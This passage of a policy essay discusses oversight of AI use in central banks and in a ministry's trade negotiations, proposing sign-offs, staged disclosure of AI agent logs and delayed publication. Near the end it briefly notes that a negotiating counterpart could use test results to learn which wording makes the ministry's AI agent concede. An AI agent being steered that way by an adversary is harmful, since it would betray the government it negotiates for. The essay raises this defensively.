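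Her list could be applied to the ECB's inflation model. When the model's range lies above the staff projection, the head of forecasting could sign a note recording the range, the model's version and its known weaknesses. The chief economist could then record whether the higher range influenced the briefing, and why. The committee would still answer to parliament for the whole decision. The signatures would help the bank find errors, but no committee member should be able to use them as an excuse.

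By Mustacchi's argument, the Bank of Russia would also need a named reviewer for any AI output from the first stage of its analysis that reaches the board.

### Disclosure without revealing the position

Before Parliament votes on the dairy treaty, it has a strong claim to know how the ministry used AI, because afterwards it can do little except criticise. But disclosing the log would reveal the ministry's negotiating position to the neighbouring country. The ministry can reduce this conflict by giving different people different material at different times.

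| Who | When | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Before or during the talks | That the ministry uses an AI agent, for which tasks, and which office answers for it |
| A parliamentary committee in closed session | During the talks and before the vote | The task card, test results, known failures, and how often officials changed the advice |
| The audit office, or a court under protective rules | When it needs them | The full log and sign-off records |
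| The public | After a fixed period | The records, minus whatever would still cause harm |

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The EU treaties require that the European Parliament be fully informed at all stages of the procedure for international agreements. During the trade talks with the United States that began in 2013, members of the Parliament could read confidential negotiating texts in secure rooms. A committee could just as easily use such a room to read AI records such as task cards.

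A parliamentarian who finds something worrying in a reading room may be unable to discuss it in public or show it to an outside expert, but she can ask the minister to correct it or vote against the treaty. The committee also needs technical staff with clearance, because someone who sees a log of 40 tool calls for an hour will understand little of it.

Central banks have more experience with delayed publication. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years, and the Bank of England publishes its transcripts after eight. Delay works well for interest rates because most of the market-sensitive information loses its value once the decision is public. Negotiating positions can stay useful for longer. If the ministry reveals that it would have accepted a dairy tariff of 3%, the next country to negotiate will start from there. The ministry should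 therefore base the delay on how long the position stays useful, and an outside body such as the audit office should check that the ministry doesn't keep extending the deadline.

Officials may change what they write if they know it will be published, even years later. Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the Federal Reserve's meetings before and after members learned in 1993 that transcripts would become public. They found evidence that members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more. Officials who use AI can avoid the record more easily than those committee members could, by putting sensitive questions to a chatbot on a private phone. A ministry that publishes its logs needs a clear ban on this and an approved tool good enough that staff don't want another one.

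A court dispute over the treaty itself raises a separate difficulty, because the opposing party may be the government from which the ministry was hiding its position. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a tribunal consult the preparatory work when a clause is ambiguous. One side's internal drafts usually carry little weight as preparatory work, so the ministry would have good grounds to resist handing over the whole log. It could offer the tribunal only the entries relevant to the disputed clause and have an independent expert confirm that none were left out.

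Even the first row of the table carries a security risk. It omits the supplier's name because a foreign intelligence service could use the name to choose a target. Detailed test results could also help a counterpart learn which wording makes the agent concede. These are good reasons to keep such details for the closed session, but much weaker reasons to hide the ministry's use of AI, which other governments will probably assume.
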